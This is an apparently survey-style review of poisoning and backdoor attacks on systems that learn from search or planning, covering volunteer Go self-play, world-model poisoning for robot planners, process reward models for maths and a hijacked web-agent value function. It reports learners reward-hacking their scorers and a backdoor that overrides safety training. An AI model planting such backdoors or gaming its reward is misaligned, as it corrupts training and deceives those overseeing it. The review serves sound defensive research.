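KataGo publishes its games and asks people to report odd ones. A human reviewer might well notice a game that is full of absurd moves or ends for no reason. False policy targets are harder to spot, because a volunteer could change only the search probabilities that go with the moves, and the game would still look normal. People can also review only a tiny share of the data, which comes in at more than 20 million rows a week.

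Projects also measure networks' strength by playing them against each other. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018), a contributor describes two rules for adopting a new network. Leela Zero required it to win 55 per cent of its games against the current one. Leela Chess Zero tolerated a loss of up to 50 Elo points, or a score of about 43 per cent, to keep improving quickly and reject only clear failures. The contributor argues that an overfitted network wouldn't pass Leela Zero's test.

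A match measures overall strength, so it can miss an error that rarely affects the result. Shen and Xia's backdoored program would have passed either test on its record against the cleanly trained version. If a project compares each network only with the one before it, a 50-point tolerance also lets a series of smaller losses accumulate. At SAI, the client that volunteers run to generate self-play games also plays the matches between versions, so a malicious volunteer could falsify both.

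None of these checks repeats a volunteer's search on a trusted machine to see whether the targets are right.

### A backdoor in a training component

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas and colleagues, tests an attack through software that the trainer itself relies on. The attack, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, which holds a learner's recent experience until the trainer uses it. When a trigger appears in the game image, the altered buffer changes the stored experience so that the learner gets credit for an action the attacker has chosen. Otherwise, the buffer works normally. The attack altered at most 0.025 per cent of the samples, or about 20,000 in a run of 80 million steps.

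Vyas and colleagues trained learners on six Atari games and tested each attack over 150 episodes. The backdoored learners kept 76 to 100 per cent of normal performance without the trigger, but their scores fell by 41 to 100 per cent when it was present. The attack reliably controlled the learners' actions in only three games. In Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, they took the attacker's action in at least 96 per cent of the triggered steps, compared with only 23 to 31 per cent in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. Breakout's figure was 30 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that random choice among its four actions would give.

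Vyas and colleagues say the backdoor survives full retraining because training a new network with the same buffer plants it again, even if the new network has a different structure. They argue this from the design and did not test it. Their experiments with existing defences covered only their other attack, which edits the weights of a finished model. The argument is sound as long as the buffer stays in place, but it also implies that retraining from scratch with a clean buffer would remove the backdoor.

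These learners don't use a planner, so the experiment covers only the step from stored data to the learner. The attack is also direct, because the buffer changes the training examples themselves. In a volunteer project, every search uses the same client, and a compromised client could make the attack indirect by distorting the leaf evaluations. All volunteers would then upload the same kind of false target, so no single account would stand out. Restarting from an earlier network, as Shawul suggested, wouldn't help while people kept running that client.

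## Poisoned world models

A system that plans inside a world model takes every future it considers from the model's predictions, so the model can be a single point of failure, like the client that a Go project's volunteers share. MuZero trains its own world model, but as these models become more expensive to train, developers are beginning to download them instead. Some also update them with data from robots in use. An attacker can interfere with either the download or the updates.

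### Two ways to use a world model

A world model for robots usually includes an encoder, which compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, that describes the present situation. The model then predicts how the latent state will change after any proposed action. Most systems also predict the reward.

TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, uses these predictions to choose actions at run time. At each step it proposes several hundred short action sequences and scores them. With the usual three steps of look-ahead, the score is

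score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

The r terms are predicted rewards, γ is the discount, and Q is the leaf evaluation. TD-MPC2 samples new action sequences near the best ones and repeats this a few times. It then takes the first action of one of the best sequences and plans again at the next step, without changing any weights.

DreamerV3 uses its world model to train a policy network, called the actor. The actor proposes actions, the model predicts what would follow, and the trainer adjusts the actor's weights towards actions with a higher predicted return (total reward). The actor can therefore learn without acting in the real environment. Once trained, it chooses an action from the current latent state without looking ahead.

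In TD-MPC2, a false prediction from the world model misleads the decisions made with that model, and replacing it with a sound model would fix the problem. In DreamerV3, a false prediction can change the actor's weights, so the actor would need retraining as well. Only DreamerV3 therefore passes the manipulation on to a learner, but its actor learns from predicted returns, whereas MuZero learns from the results of a search.

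Four papers from 2026 describe attacks on such systems. *TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) misleads an agent with a patch on its camera image. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, which alters the data used to update a world model. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) alters the world model and leaves the decision-maker frozen. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) poisons a world model before the victim plans with it or trains a new actor on it.

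| Study | Victim systems | What the attacker alters | Does an actor train on the false predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 | The camera image at run time; no training data | No |
| Hu and colleagues | TD-MPC2, DINO-WM | 10% of the update data in the main tests | No |
| Huang and colleagues | TD-MPC2, DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer | The world model; 30% of the data in the poisoning stage involves the trigger | No |
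| Riaño and colleagues, planner | LeWorldModel | The world model before release; none of the victim's data | No |
| Riaño and colleagues, actor | DreamerV3 | The world model before release; none of the victim's data | Yes |

### Why small errors can change a decision

Suppose a robot compares plan A, which would earn 10, with plan B, which would earn 9.5. If the world model underrates A by 0.3 and overrates B by 0.3, it predicts 9.7 and 9.8, and the planner chooses B. If the model instead overrates both plans by 3, it predicts 13 and 12.5, and the planner still chooses A. The second error is ten times larger but doesn't change the choice, because the planner uses only the order of the scores.

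A wrong choice between two nearly equal plans also loses little value. If no score is off by more than ε, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the example, the robot loses 0.5, and with errors of this size it could lose at most 0.6 in one decision.

The loss can be much larger for two reasons. First, the planner makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and a walking robot that falls over earns little from then on. Second, a small error in the predicted state can cause a large error in the predicted return. If a model predicts that a foot will land one centimetre inside the edge of a ledge and it lands one centimetre outside, the predicted position is off by only two centimetres, but the predicted return may be badly wrong. A defender who measures only errors in predicted states could miss this.

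### A patch that reorders the plans

Duan and colleagues argue that a planner chooses its actions based on a few high-scoring futures, so they designed their patch to lower those scores specifically. The attacker needs full access to the model to design the patch but doesn't change its weights or training data. The attack isn't poisoning, because the system doesn't learn from it, though Duan and colleagues call it a backdoor.

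With the patch in view, TD-MPC2's return fell by 98 per cent on a running task and 92 per cent on a walking task. A random patch reduced it by only 9 and 2 per cent. The designed patch also changed how the imagined futures were ranked. The attack almost stopped working when Duan and colleagues removed the part that targeted high-scoring futures.

DreamerV3 lost much less on the same two tasks, 23 and 19 per cent. This may be because its actor doesn't compare plans at run time, so a patch can only distort how it represents the present situation. DreamerV3 lost more than 90 per cent on four Atari games, but it also did so with a random patch, so those games are poor evidence that ranking matters.

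### Altered data for a world-model update

SWAAP attacks TD-MPC2 when a developer updates TD-MPC2's world model. The model has already learned from a million clean records, and the update adds 5,000 more. Each record contains a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. The attacker can change the situation that followed in up to 500 records. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the model's weights and training method and can collect clean data from the same environment.

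Hu and colleagues look for a world model that would lead to bad plans while staying close to the true dynamics. They then alter the records so that ordinary training moves the victim's model towards that one. The altered records go directly into the world model's training data, but they affect behaviour indirectly, through the planner.

The return fell in all twelve tasks of the main comparison, by 4 to 25 per cent. Three of them show how loosely the damage tracked the model's prediction error:

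| Task | Return before and after | Relative prediction error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dog run | 637 → 478 | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Humanoid walk | 868 → 775 | 9.2% → 11.0% |
| Push an object | 1,784 → 1,641 | 8.0% → 17.1% |

In the dog task, a small rise in prediction error came with a 25 per cent loss in return. In the pushing task, the error more than doubled but the return fell by only 8 per cent. The claim that the poisoned model stays close to the true dynamics therefore holds only for some tasks. Hu and colleagues don't claim that a defender would be unable to distinguish the models.

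A version of the attack that used a randomly distorted model as its target usually did less harm, but in the pushing task it did more, reducing the return to 1,476. Searching for a harmful model evidently doesn't always make the attack more damaging, partly because altering a limited number of records may not be enough to reproduce the model the search finds.

The main results use settings that favour stealth. With a looser setting on the humanoid task, altering 1 per cent of the records reduced the return from 866 to 844, altering 10 per cent reduced it to 521, and altering 30 per cent to 242. Unaltered data diluted the effect. When the attacker still altered 500 records but the update contained 25,000, the return was 679. Results varied widely between episodes, so these figures are a better guide to the trend than to exact amounts.

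Looking further ahead made the attack worse. Hu and colleagues varied the planner's settings on the humanoid task, with ten episodes for each result:

| Candidate sequences | Steps ahead | Return, clean model | Return, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 788 | 347 |
| 512 | 3 | 855 | 594 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 875 | 656 |
| 512 | 6 | 687 | 49 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 812 | 87 |

More candidates helped somewhat, but doubling the look-ahead from three to six steps nearly destroyed the poisoned planner's performance, while the clean one still worked well. The error bound by Shah and colleagues had suggested the opposite, because discounting makes a false leaf evaluation matter less in a deeper search, but the bound assumes that the steps before the leaf are correct. In a poisoned world model, each extra step adds a prediction that may be wrong, and the next prediction builds on it.

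There is less evidence from other settings. The success rate of DINO-WM, a planner that works from images, fell from 92 to 77 per cent on a pushing task after an update with 15 per cent altered data. In another test, the attacker used a single-task world model to prepare the altered data, while the victim used a different model that covered several tasks. The victim's return fell by just under a fifth on each of the two tasks tested, but the spread between episodes was larger than the fall.

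### A poisoned model with a frozen decision-maker

Huang and colleagues start with a trained agent and alter its world model so that the agent takes a fixed action when a magenta ball appears in the scene. The attacker has full access to training, including the finished actor or planner, but leaves the actor or planner unchanged. In most tests, the ball was visible for about 16 per cent of the episode.

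Without the ball, the poisoned agents kept at least 98.8 per cent of their normal return. The attack results below come from two tasks in the DeepMind Control benchmark. The distance is the typical gap between the agent's action and the attacker's in each dimension, so a lower number means the attacker has more control.

| Agent | Distance, unpoisoned | Distance, ball visible | Distance, after the ball has gone | Loss of return |
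|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 45% |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 47% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 18% |

DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer retain information about earlier images in their latent state, so a brief appearance of the ball can affect later actions. TD-MPC2 plans from a short sequence of recent images, and its behaviour returns to normal soon after the ball disappears. When the ball stayed in view for a whole episode of one task, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8 per cent of its return.

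The success rates in the paper's other benchmarks are harder to interpret because each condition had only ten episodes per task, and in one benchmark even an unpoisoned agent succeeded 25 per cent less often when the ball appeared.

The paper's subtitle calls the attack "imagination steering", which fits TD-MPC2 better than the other two agents. DreamerV3's actor doesn't use imagined futures when it acts. The altered model gives it a false latent state, and the actor responds as it learned to in its earlier, clean training. The actor never trains on the poisoned model, so this experiment doesn't show a manipulation reaching a learner's weights, although it includes a system that could learn that way.

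Riaño and colleagues also attack planning at run time in a system called LeWorldModel, which looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal image. On an arm-reaching task, the original model succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes. The poisoned model succeeded in 78 per cent without the trigger and 11 per cent with it. When the trigger appeared only in the middle of an episode, the planner followed the attacker during that period and then completed the task. The attack also worked despite large changes in how many plans the victim's planner considered and how long it refined them.

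### An actor trained on a poisoned model

In the DreamerV3 experiments by Riaño and colleagues, the attacker finishes poisoning the world model before the victim downloads it. The victim then uses clean data to train a new reward predictor, a new actor and a new critic (a network that estimates values). The trigger, a red patch on the image, never appears in this training.

An actor can learn to respond to an attacker's patch from a latent state it encounters in ordinary training. The poisoned encoder maps any image containing the patch to roughly this state. From there, the world model falsely predicts that every action except the one the attacker wants leads to a bad situation with no way out, so the actor learns to take that action. Later, when the patch makes the encoder produce the state, the actor takes the same action.

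| Task | Return with a clean model | Return with a poisoned model | Return with a poisoned model and the patch | Action dimensions close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 958 | 961 | 42 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah, running | 874 | 861 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped, walking | 697 | 519 | 209 | 8 of 12 |
| Walker, running | 491 | 445 | 40 | 4 of 6 |

The patch alone did not cause the collapse. It barely changed the returns of actors trained on clean world models, which stayed at 940 in the walking task and fell from 887 to 875 in the cheetah task. The attack was less stealthy in the quadruped task, where the actor trained on the poisoned world model lost about a quarter of its return even without the patch. A victim with no clean model for comparison might not notice this loss.

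Misreading an image could be enough to make a robot fall, so a low return doesn't prove that the false predictions changed the actor. Riaño and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately. Without the false prediction that other actions end badly, the walker still collapsed when it saw the patch, with a return of 52, but its actions no longer resembled the attacker's. So the false latent state can cause the fall, but the actor chooses a particular action because of what it learned from the false predictions. The trained actor uses the encoder but not the predictions, so its preference for that action must be in its weights.

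Of the four papers, this one comes closest to indirect poisoning of a learner. An unaltered trainer, using clean data and the victim's own reward, produces an actor with a backdoor because the trainer relies on the world model's false predictions. Two steps in the AlphaZero path are missing. The actor doesn't imitate a search, and the world model stays fixed while the actor trains, so the actor's new behavior doesn't affect later predictions.

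### One model and many policies

A poisoned world model could affect every policy trained on it. Riaño and colleagues point out that their attacker doesn't need to know the victim's reward, so victims who download the same model could all get the backdoor, even if they have different goals.

The results from the walker's running task partly support this argument. The attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim trained an actor to run. The patch still reduced the return from 445 to 40, but two of the six joints moved opposite to the direction the attacker wanted. Riaño and colleagues suggest that the actor settled on a pose that suits running better. If so, the attacker could still disrupt later policies but would have less control over what they do.

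The attack also worked on actors trained with imagined futures of 5, 15 and 25 steps. All these tests used the same kind of learner, and the test with a new goal kept the same simulated body. Nobody appears to have followed one poisoned model through many independent projects, or trained a new world model on the behaviour of hijacked actors to see whether the fault carries over.

An ordinary simulator with hand-written rules can also be a shared weak point. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor attack called Daze, which manipulates how a simulator responds to actions and does not depend on the rewards. Riaño and colleagues say their attack on actors builds on this idea. A learner in a manipulated simulator trains directly on the false dynamics, with no planner or learned world model in between.

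### Detection before and after training

Hu and colleagues tested whether a defender could find SWAAP's altered records before the update. Their detector, CUSUM, compares each record with a clean model's prediction and adds up the unusual differences over a sequence. It worked moderately well when the attacker cared little about stealth, flagging 40 per cent of the poisoned sequences and 6 per cent of the clean ones in the pushing task. With the stealthier setting from the main experiments, it flagged 8 per cent of the poisoned sequences, hardly better than chance.

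A defence called TRIM made the damage worse. TRIM discards the records that differ most from a clean model's predictions, here the top 20 per cent. On the humanoid task, the return after poisoning was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed unaltered records and kept poisoned ones. This is plausible, because real robots sometimes behave unexpectedly and the attacker had made the poisoned records look ordinary. Hu and colleagues did not test detectors designed specifically for SWAAP.

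A victim who downloads a finished model has no training data to inspect but can test the model's predictions on clean images. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones. Three fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth clearly stood out. Four models are too few to estimate how often poisoned models pass these checks, but evidently some can.

They also tried to repair the models without any examples of the trigger, using the reaching task for the planner and the walking task for DreamerV3. For DreamerV3, they trained a new actor on each repaired model. The table shows performance without and with the trigger, and how often the agent's action pointed closely in the attacker's direction while the trigger was visible.

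| Repair | Planner's success | Planner follows attacker | Actor's return | Actor follows attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 11% | 95% | 961 → 42 | 100% |
| Further training on clean data | 81% → 8% | 39% | 946 → 24 | 100% |
| Removing 10% of units that are least active on clean data, then retraining | 82% → 7% | 39% | 947 → 42 | 100% |
| Retraining with a briefly retrained copy as teacher | 67% → 5% | 27% | 953 → 42 | 100% |
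| Removing 20% of units that are sensitive to small disturbances | 77% → 5% | 62% | 920 → 22 | 0% |

Some repairs removed much of the attacker's control over the action and three had no effect on it, but none in the table restored normal performance when the trigger was present. Each new actor learned the same response to the trigger from the repaired model, so retraining the actor doesn't help while the model stays poisoned. Riaño and colleagues attribute the failures to clean data, which never expose the model's response to the trigger. Much more aggressive retraining removed the backdoor from the walking task, but it also reduced the normal return from 961 to roughly 650.

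Huang and colleagues had similar results with other repairs on a single DreamerV3 task. Removing 15 per cent of the model's least active features and retraining it reduced the loss of return from 50 to 28 per cent. This repair greatly weakened the attack once the ball was gone, but the agent still took the attacker's action while the ball was visible. SHINE, which tries to identify the features behind a triggered decision, left the backdoor intact and reduced the normal return by a third. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out, had almost no effect.

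### Detection at run time

Filtering the camera image weakened Duan and colleagues' patch attack but did not stop it. Blurring helped more than reducing the number of colour levels, which had little effect.

Riaño and colleagues tested a detector called STRIP, which blends each incoming image with several clean ones. A normal image leads to different actions in different blends, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the same action. STRIP perfectly separated images with the red patch from clean ones but did much worse on images with a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It also had to rerun the planner for each of eight blends, which is too slow for real-time control.

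A faster version compared latent states instead of actions and detected both triggers perfectly. Riaño and colleagues then changed the attack so that blending hid the trigger. Detection fell to chance, while the attack still hijacked 96 per cent of the episodes with a trigger. Another detector, DECREE, searched for an image pattern that would map many different scenes to one latent state. It could distinguish poisoned models from clean ones only if the defender already knew the attacker's chosen state, because the scores otherwise overlapped too much.

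Even perfect detection doesn't give the robot a safe action, because a moving robot can't simply stop responding. A planner can compare the predicted next state with what happens, but only after it has taken the first bad action. DreamerV3 can't make this check while training its actor, because imagined futures have no real outcomes to compare with.

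## Language models trained on tree search

A language model that tries several ways to finish a maths problem is also exploring imagined futures, but its developers can check each result if they know the right answer. That made mathematics an obvious place to apply the AlphaZero pattern to text. The model writes solutions, a search or a scoring model selects the good ones, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make similar solutions more likely.

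### Reasoning steps as moves

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A search that treated every token as a move would face tens of thousands of options at each turn, so most systems search over whole reasoning steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual translation:

| Board game | Maths problem |
|---|---|
| Position | The question and the steps written so far |
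| Move | The next step, a sentence or a paragraph |
| End of the game | A final answer |
| Result | Whether the answer is correct |
| Policy | The probability that the language model gives each next step |
| Value estimate | The chance of reaching the correct answer from here |

A developer can estimate the value of a partial solution by having the language model complete it several times and counting how many completions reach the right answer, much as early tree search used random play-outs. Generating the completions is slow, and counting the correct ones requires a known answer. A process reward model can instead evaluate the leaves of a search by reading the solution so far and scoring its latest step. Developers often train this model on counts from sampled completions.

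### Valuing a step by its completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this method to label steps without human annotators. A second language model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from a given step. The step then gets one of two labels:

soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches it, otherwise 0

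Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h for an hour and then at 90 km/h for another hour, and the question asks for its average speed. The answer is 75 km/h. With eight completions from each of three possible first steps, the labels might look like this:

| First step | Sound? | Completions reaching 75 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car covers 60 + 90 = 150 km in two hours | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
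| The average speed of a trip is always the average of the speeds on its parts | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| The car covers 60 + 90 = 140 km in two hours | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The false rule gets the highest soft label because it gives the right answer when both parts of the trip take the same amount of time. If the car spent two hours at 60 and one at 90, the true average would be 70, but the rule would still give 75. In the third row, two completions corrected the faulty sum, which was enough for a hard label of 1.

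More completions make this last kind of mistake more common. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer 20 per cent of the time, its chance of getting a hard label of 1 is 59 per cent with four completions (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83 per cent with eight. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked the hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, the labels were 86 per cent accurate with four completions and less accurate with more, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more completions, but a scorer trained on them performed about as well as one trained on hard labels.

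### From scored steps to trained weights

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their process reward model on about 440,000 labelled solutions. They used it to choose the best of 256 finished solutions, which changed only the answer selected. They also used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which affected the language model's weights. This training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. A reward model that scored only whole solutions raised accuracy less, to 81.8 and 31.3 per cent.

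The same experiments show how a scorer can fall behind the model it trains. Before the reinforcement learning, choosing solutions by their step scores beat a majority vote by 2.2 percentage points on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Afterwards, it did worse than the vote by 1.2 points. Wang, Li and colleagues think the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. They also found that small scorers chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. In the worked example of a poisoned search, more simulations likewise concentrated the visits on whatever the evaluator overrated.

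Two systems from 2024, ReST-MCTS* and AlphaLLM, trained on the results of tree search, whereas Math-Shepherd only borrowed from it the idea of valuing a step by its outcomes. ReST-MCTS* used a process reward model to guide a tree search, calculated step values from the finished tree, and trained both the language model and the reward model on the results. AlphaLLM guided its search with three learned critics: a value function, a scorer for steps and a scorer for whole solutions.

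In January 2025, Guan and colleagues published rStar-Math, which comes close to AlphaZero's full loop. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, a small language model proposes steps, each with an explanation and Python code. The system runs the code to check the step, and MCTS builds complete solutions from the steps that pass. Guan and colleagues began with 747,000 maths problems and improved both the language model and its process reward model in each of four rounds. The final model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), solved 90.0 per cent of MATH problems and 53.3 per cent of those on the AIME, a difficult American competition.

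Running the code catches arithmetic slips and steps that make no computational sense. It wouldn't necessarily catch the false rule about average speeds, because (60 + 90)/2 is valid Python.

Developers have since used tree search to generate training data for instruction following, safety training, medicine, chemistry and models that handle images, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Answers to many of these tasks are harder to check than answers to arithmetic problems.

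### Right answers from wrong steps

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared scorers trained on step labels from sampled completions, from a language model acting as a judge, and from people. They tested each scorer on ProcessBench, where the scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. They also had each scorer choose the best of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen answer was right.

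| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Finding errors (F1 score) | Choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score is high only if the scorer both finds errors in flawed solutions and accepts sound ones. Human labels gave the best results on this test, although they were the smallest dataset, but the larger set of completion labels gave better results for choosing solutions. None of the four scorers beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2 per cent of the time.

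Zhang and colleagues explain that sampled completions predict whether the language model will eventually get the right answer, whereas a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the present step is correct. In the car example, a soft label of 1 for the false rule accurately predicts a right final answer but wrongly marks the rule as correct. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand, they found many with flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. On test cases with right answers but flawed reasoning, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38.2 per cent for one trained on human labels.

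The scorers got worse when more completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct. A likely reason is that a sound step on a hard problem may lead to the right answer only once in eight attempts, so a stricter threshold would label it wrong.

A better remedy was to keep a solution only if the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A scorer trained on them found errors far better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter scorer, also trained on filtered data, reached an F1 score of 73.5 and caught 53.9 per cent of the errors in solutions with right answers. The filter can't remove labelling errors that both methods make, and both methods used Qwen models.

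Someone who ran the completer for a developer could exploit this weakness. To promote a bad step, they could have the completer ignore it and solve the problem correctly. The final answers would all pass the developer's check, giving the bad step a high value. To suppress a good step, they could return wrong answers, although with hard labels every completion would have to end in one. The developer's scoring and training code would be unaltered, as with the rented Go server. Nobody appears to have tried this attack.

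### Learners that exploit their scorers

False step scores can also affect a model's weights without an attacker. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. They tried two process reward models and separately tracked the share of correct answers.

With a scorer called Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues then had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so they attribute 43 per cent of the gain from training to style. The other 57 per cent can hardly reflect much better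 reasoning, because accuracy was so low.

The second scorer was the 7-billion-parameter one that Zhang and colleagues released. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. The scorer gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and this sentence contains no error, so an answer that attempts nothing gets the maximum score. Even a scorer that is good at finding errors in ordinary solutions can therefore be a poor target for training.

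AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so the low accuracy isn't surprising in itself. But the reward rose to near its maximum without any corresponding improvement in accuracy, which is more important.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures with a larger learner, Qwen2.5-7B. When a conventional process reward model supplied the reward, the learner drifted towards empty or nonsensical answers. With a scorer trained without step labels, failure took considerably longer to appear, but the learner eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. These trivial answers disappeared after a further round of training for that scorer, but the learner then put its whole solution into one long step, so the scorer had only one step to mark.

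In all these cases the false scores changed the learner's weights. The learners generated whole solutions instead of imitating a tree search, so the experiments show how a faulty evaluator affects a learner directly, without a planner in between. The evaluators' weaknesses were also accidental. Someone who planted a weakness would still need the learner to come across it, though learners evidently find large weaknesses quickly during ordinary training.

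### Crafted inputs and backdoors

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a wrong solution. This search requires access to the scorer's weights. They optimised 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions and tested the result on eight others.

| Scorer | Average score on new solutions | With the 100 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
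| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The successful strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Nobody trained a learner on the inflated scores in this test, so it shows only that the attack could change which solution a search or selection procedure chooses. The Qwen scorer resisted the crafted tokens but failed completely when a learner trained on it, so passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a scorer will pass the other.

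In a simpler test, Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and left only the solution. The average score fell by just 0.07 for Qwen-7B and 0.20 for Skywork-7B, even though a scorer can't properly check a solution without knowing the problem. They conclude that current process reward models mostly detect fluent text.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) also optimises reasoning against a fixed scorer, and counts an attack only after verifying that the solution's correctness has changed. It collects an archive of many different failures to see what the archive can reveal or certify about a scorer. The attacks again change only scores, and no learner is trained on them.

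Nobody appears to have published a process reward model with a deliberate backdoor. The nearest precedent is an attack on a reward model that scores whole responses. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Rando and Tramèr (2024) tampered with the human feedback used to train such a model. Language models trained on its scores then behaved harmfully when given a trigger word such as "SUDO". The manipulation reached the learner's weights through an intermediate model, but again without a search.

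### A compromised value function in a web agent

Language models that act on websites can also use tree search. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) directly tests an attack on the value estimate in this setting. It includes 200 tasks in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent, for example towards putting a particular product in a shopping cart. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can make imperceptible changes to one image, such as the photo of a product they are selling. These changes cause a captioning model to misdescribe the image to the agent.

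At each turn, the agent's language model (GPT-4o) proposes up to three actions, and the search chooses one by its value. The search looks only one action ahead. Wu and colleagues gave the false caption to the language model, to the value function, or to both.

| Language model that proposes actions | Value function | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | None (no search) | 31% |
| Attacked | Not attacked | 26% |
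| Attacked | Attacked | 38% |
| Not attacked | Attacked | 8% |

An uncompromised value function blocked some attacks because it scored actions that served the user's goal higher. When the attacker compromised it too, the agent became easier to hijack than the version without search. If each test covered all 200 tasks, the improvement from 31 to 26 per cent is only ten tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

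In the last row, the attack affects only the value function. The language model receives a true description and would normally choose a sensible action, but the search also considers less likely ones. If one of these helps the attacker, the compromised value function can rank it first. The inflated move in the two-move example gained visits in the same way, but here the agent's weights never change, so the attack ends when the false image is gone.

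If a developer trained the agent to imitate its own search, the agent could learn to keep making a hijacked choice. No one seems to have published a test of this, or a later study that repeats the comparison of clean and compromised value functions with newer agents.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both tree search and process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. For process reward models, the developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the learner finds ways to score well without doing the task, and that retraining the scorer complicates the process.

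Tree search failed partly because it needed detailed value estimates for unfinished text, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough value model. As a result, the language model couldn't keep improving through its own searches, which AlphaZero's training depends on. Text also allows far more continuations than a chess position, which makes the search harder to guide.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers describe what they used instead. For maths, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. For programming, the system runs the code against test cases. A second rule rewards the required format. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

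advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. This method needs no value estimates for unfinished solutions, so an attacker has no leaf evaluation to falsify.

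R1-Zero, which learned only from these rules, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME. rStar-Math succeeded with search-based training in the same month, so DeepSeek's experience doesn't rule out the method for language models. But rStar-Math dealt only with mathematics, and broke its solutions into steps that a computer could run.

Removing the planner doesn't protect the rest of the training data from poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* found that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when every reward comes from a fixed check. The backdoor overrode the model's safety training when a trigger appeared.

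### Checking the final answer

Developers can limit the damage from a false value estimate without giving up tree search. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-like search for language agents in which a learned value guides which untried steps to explore. The search passes only the checked results of finished attempts back up the tree. A false value can therefore waste search time, but it doesn't enter the averages as if it were a real success.

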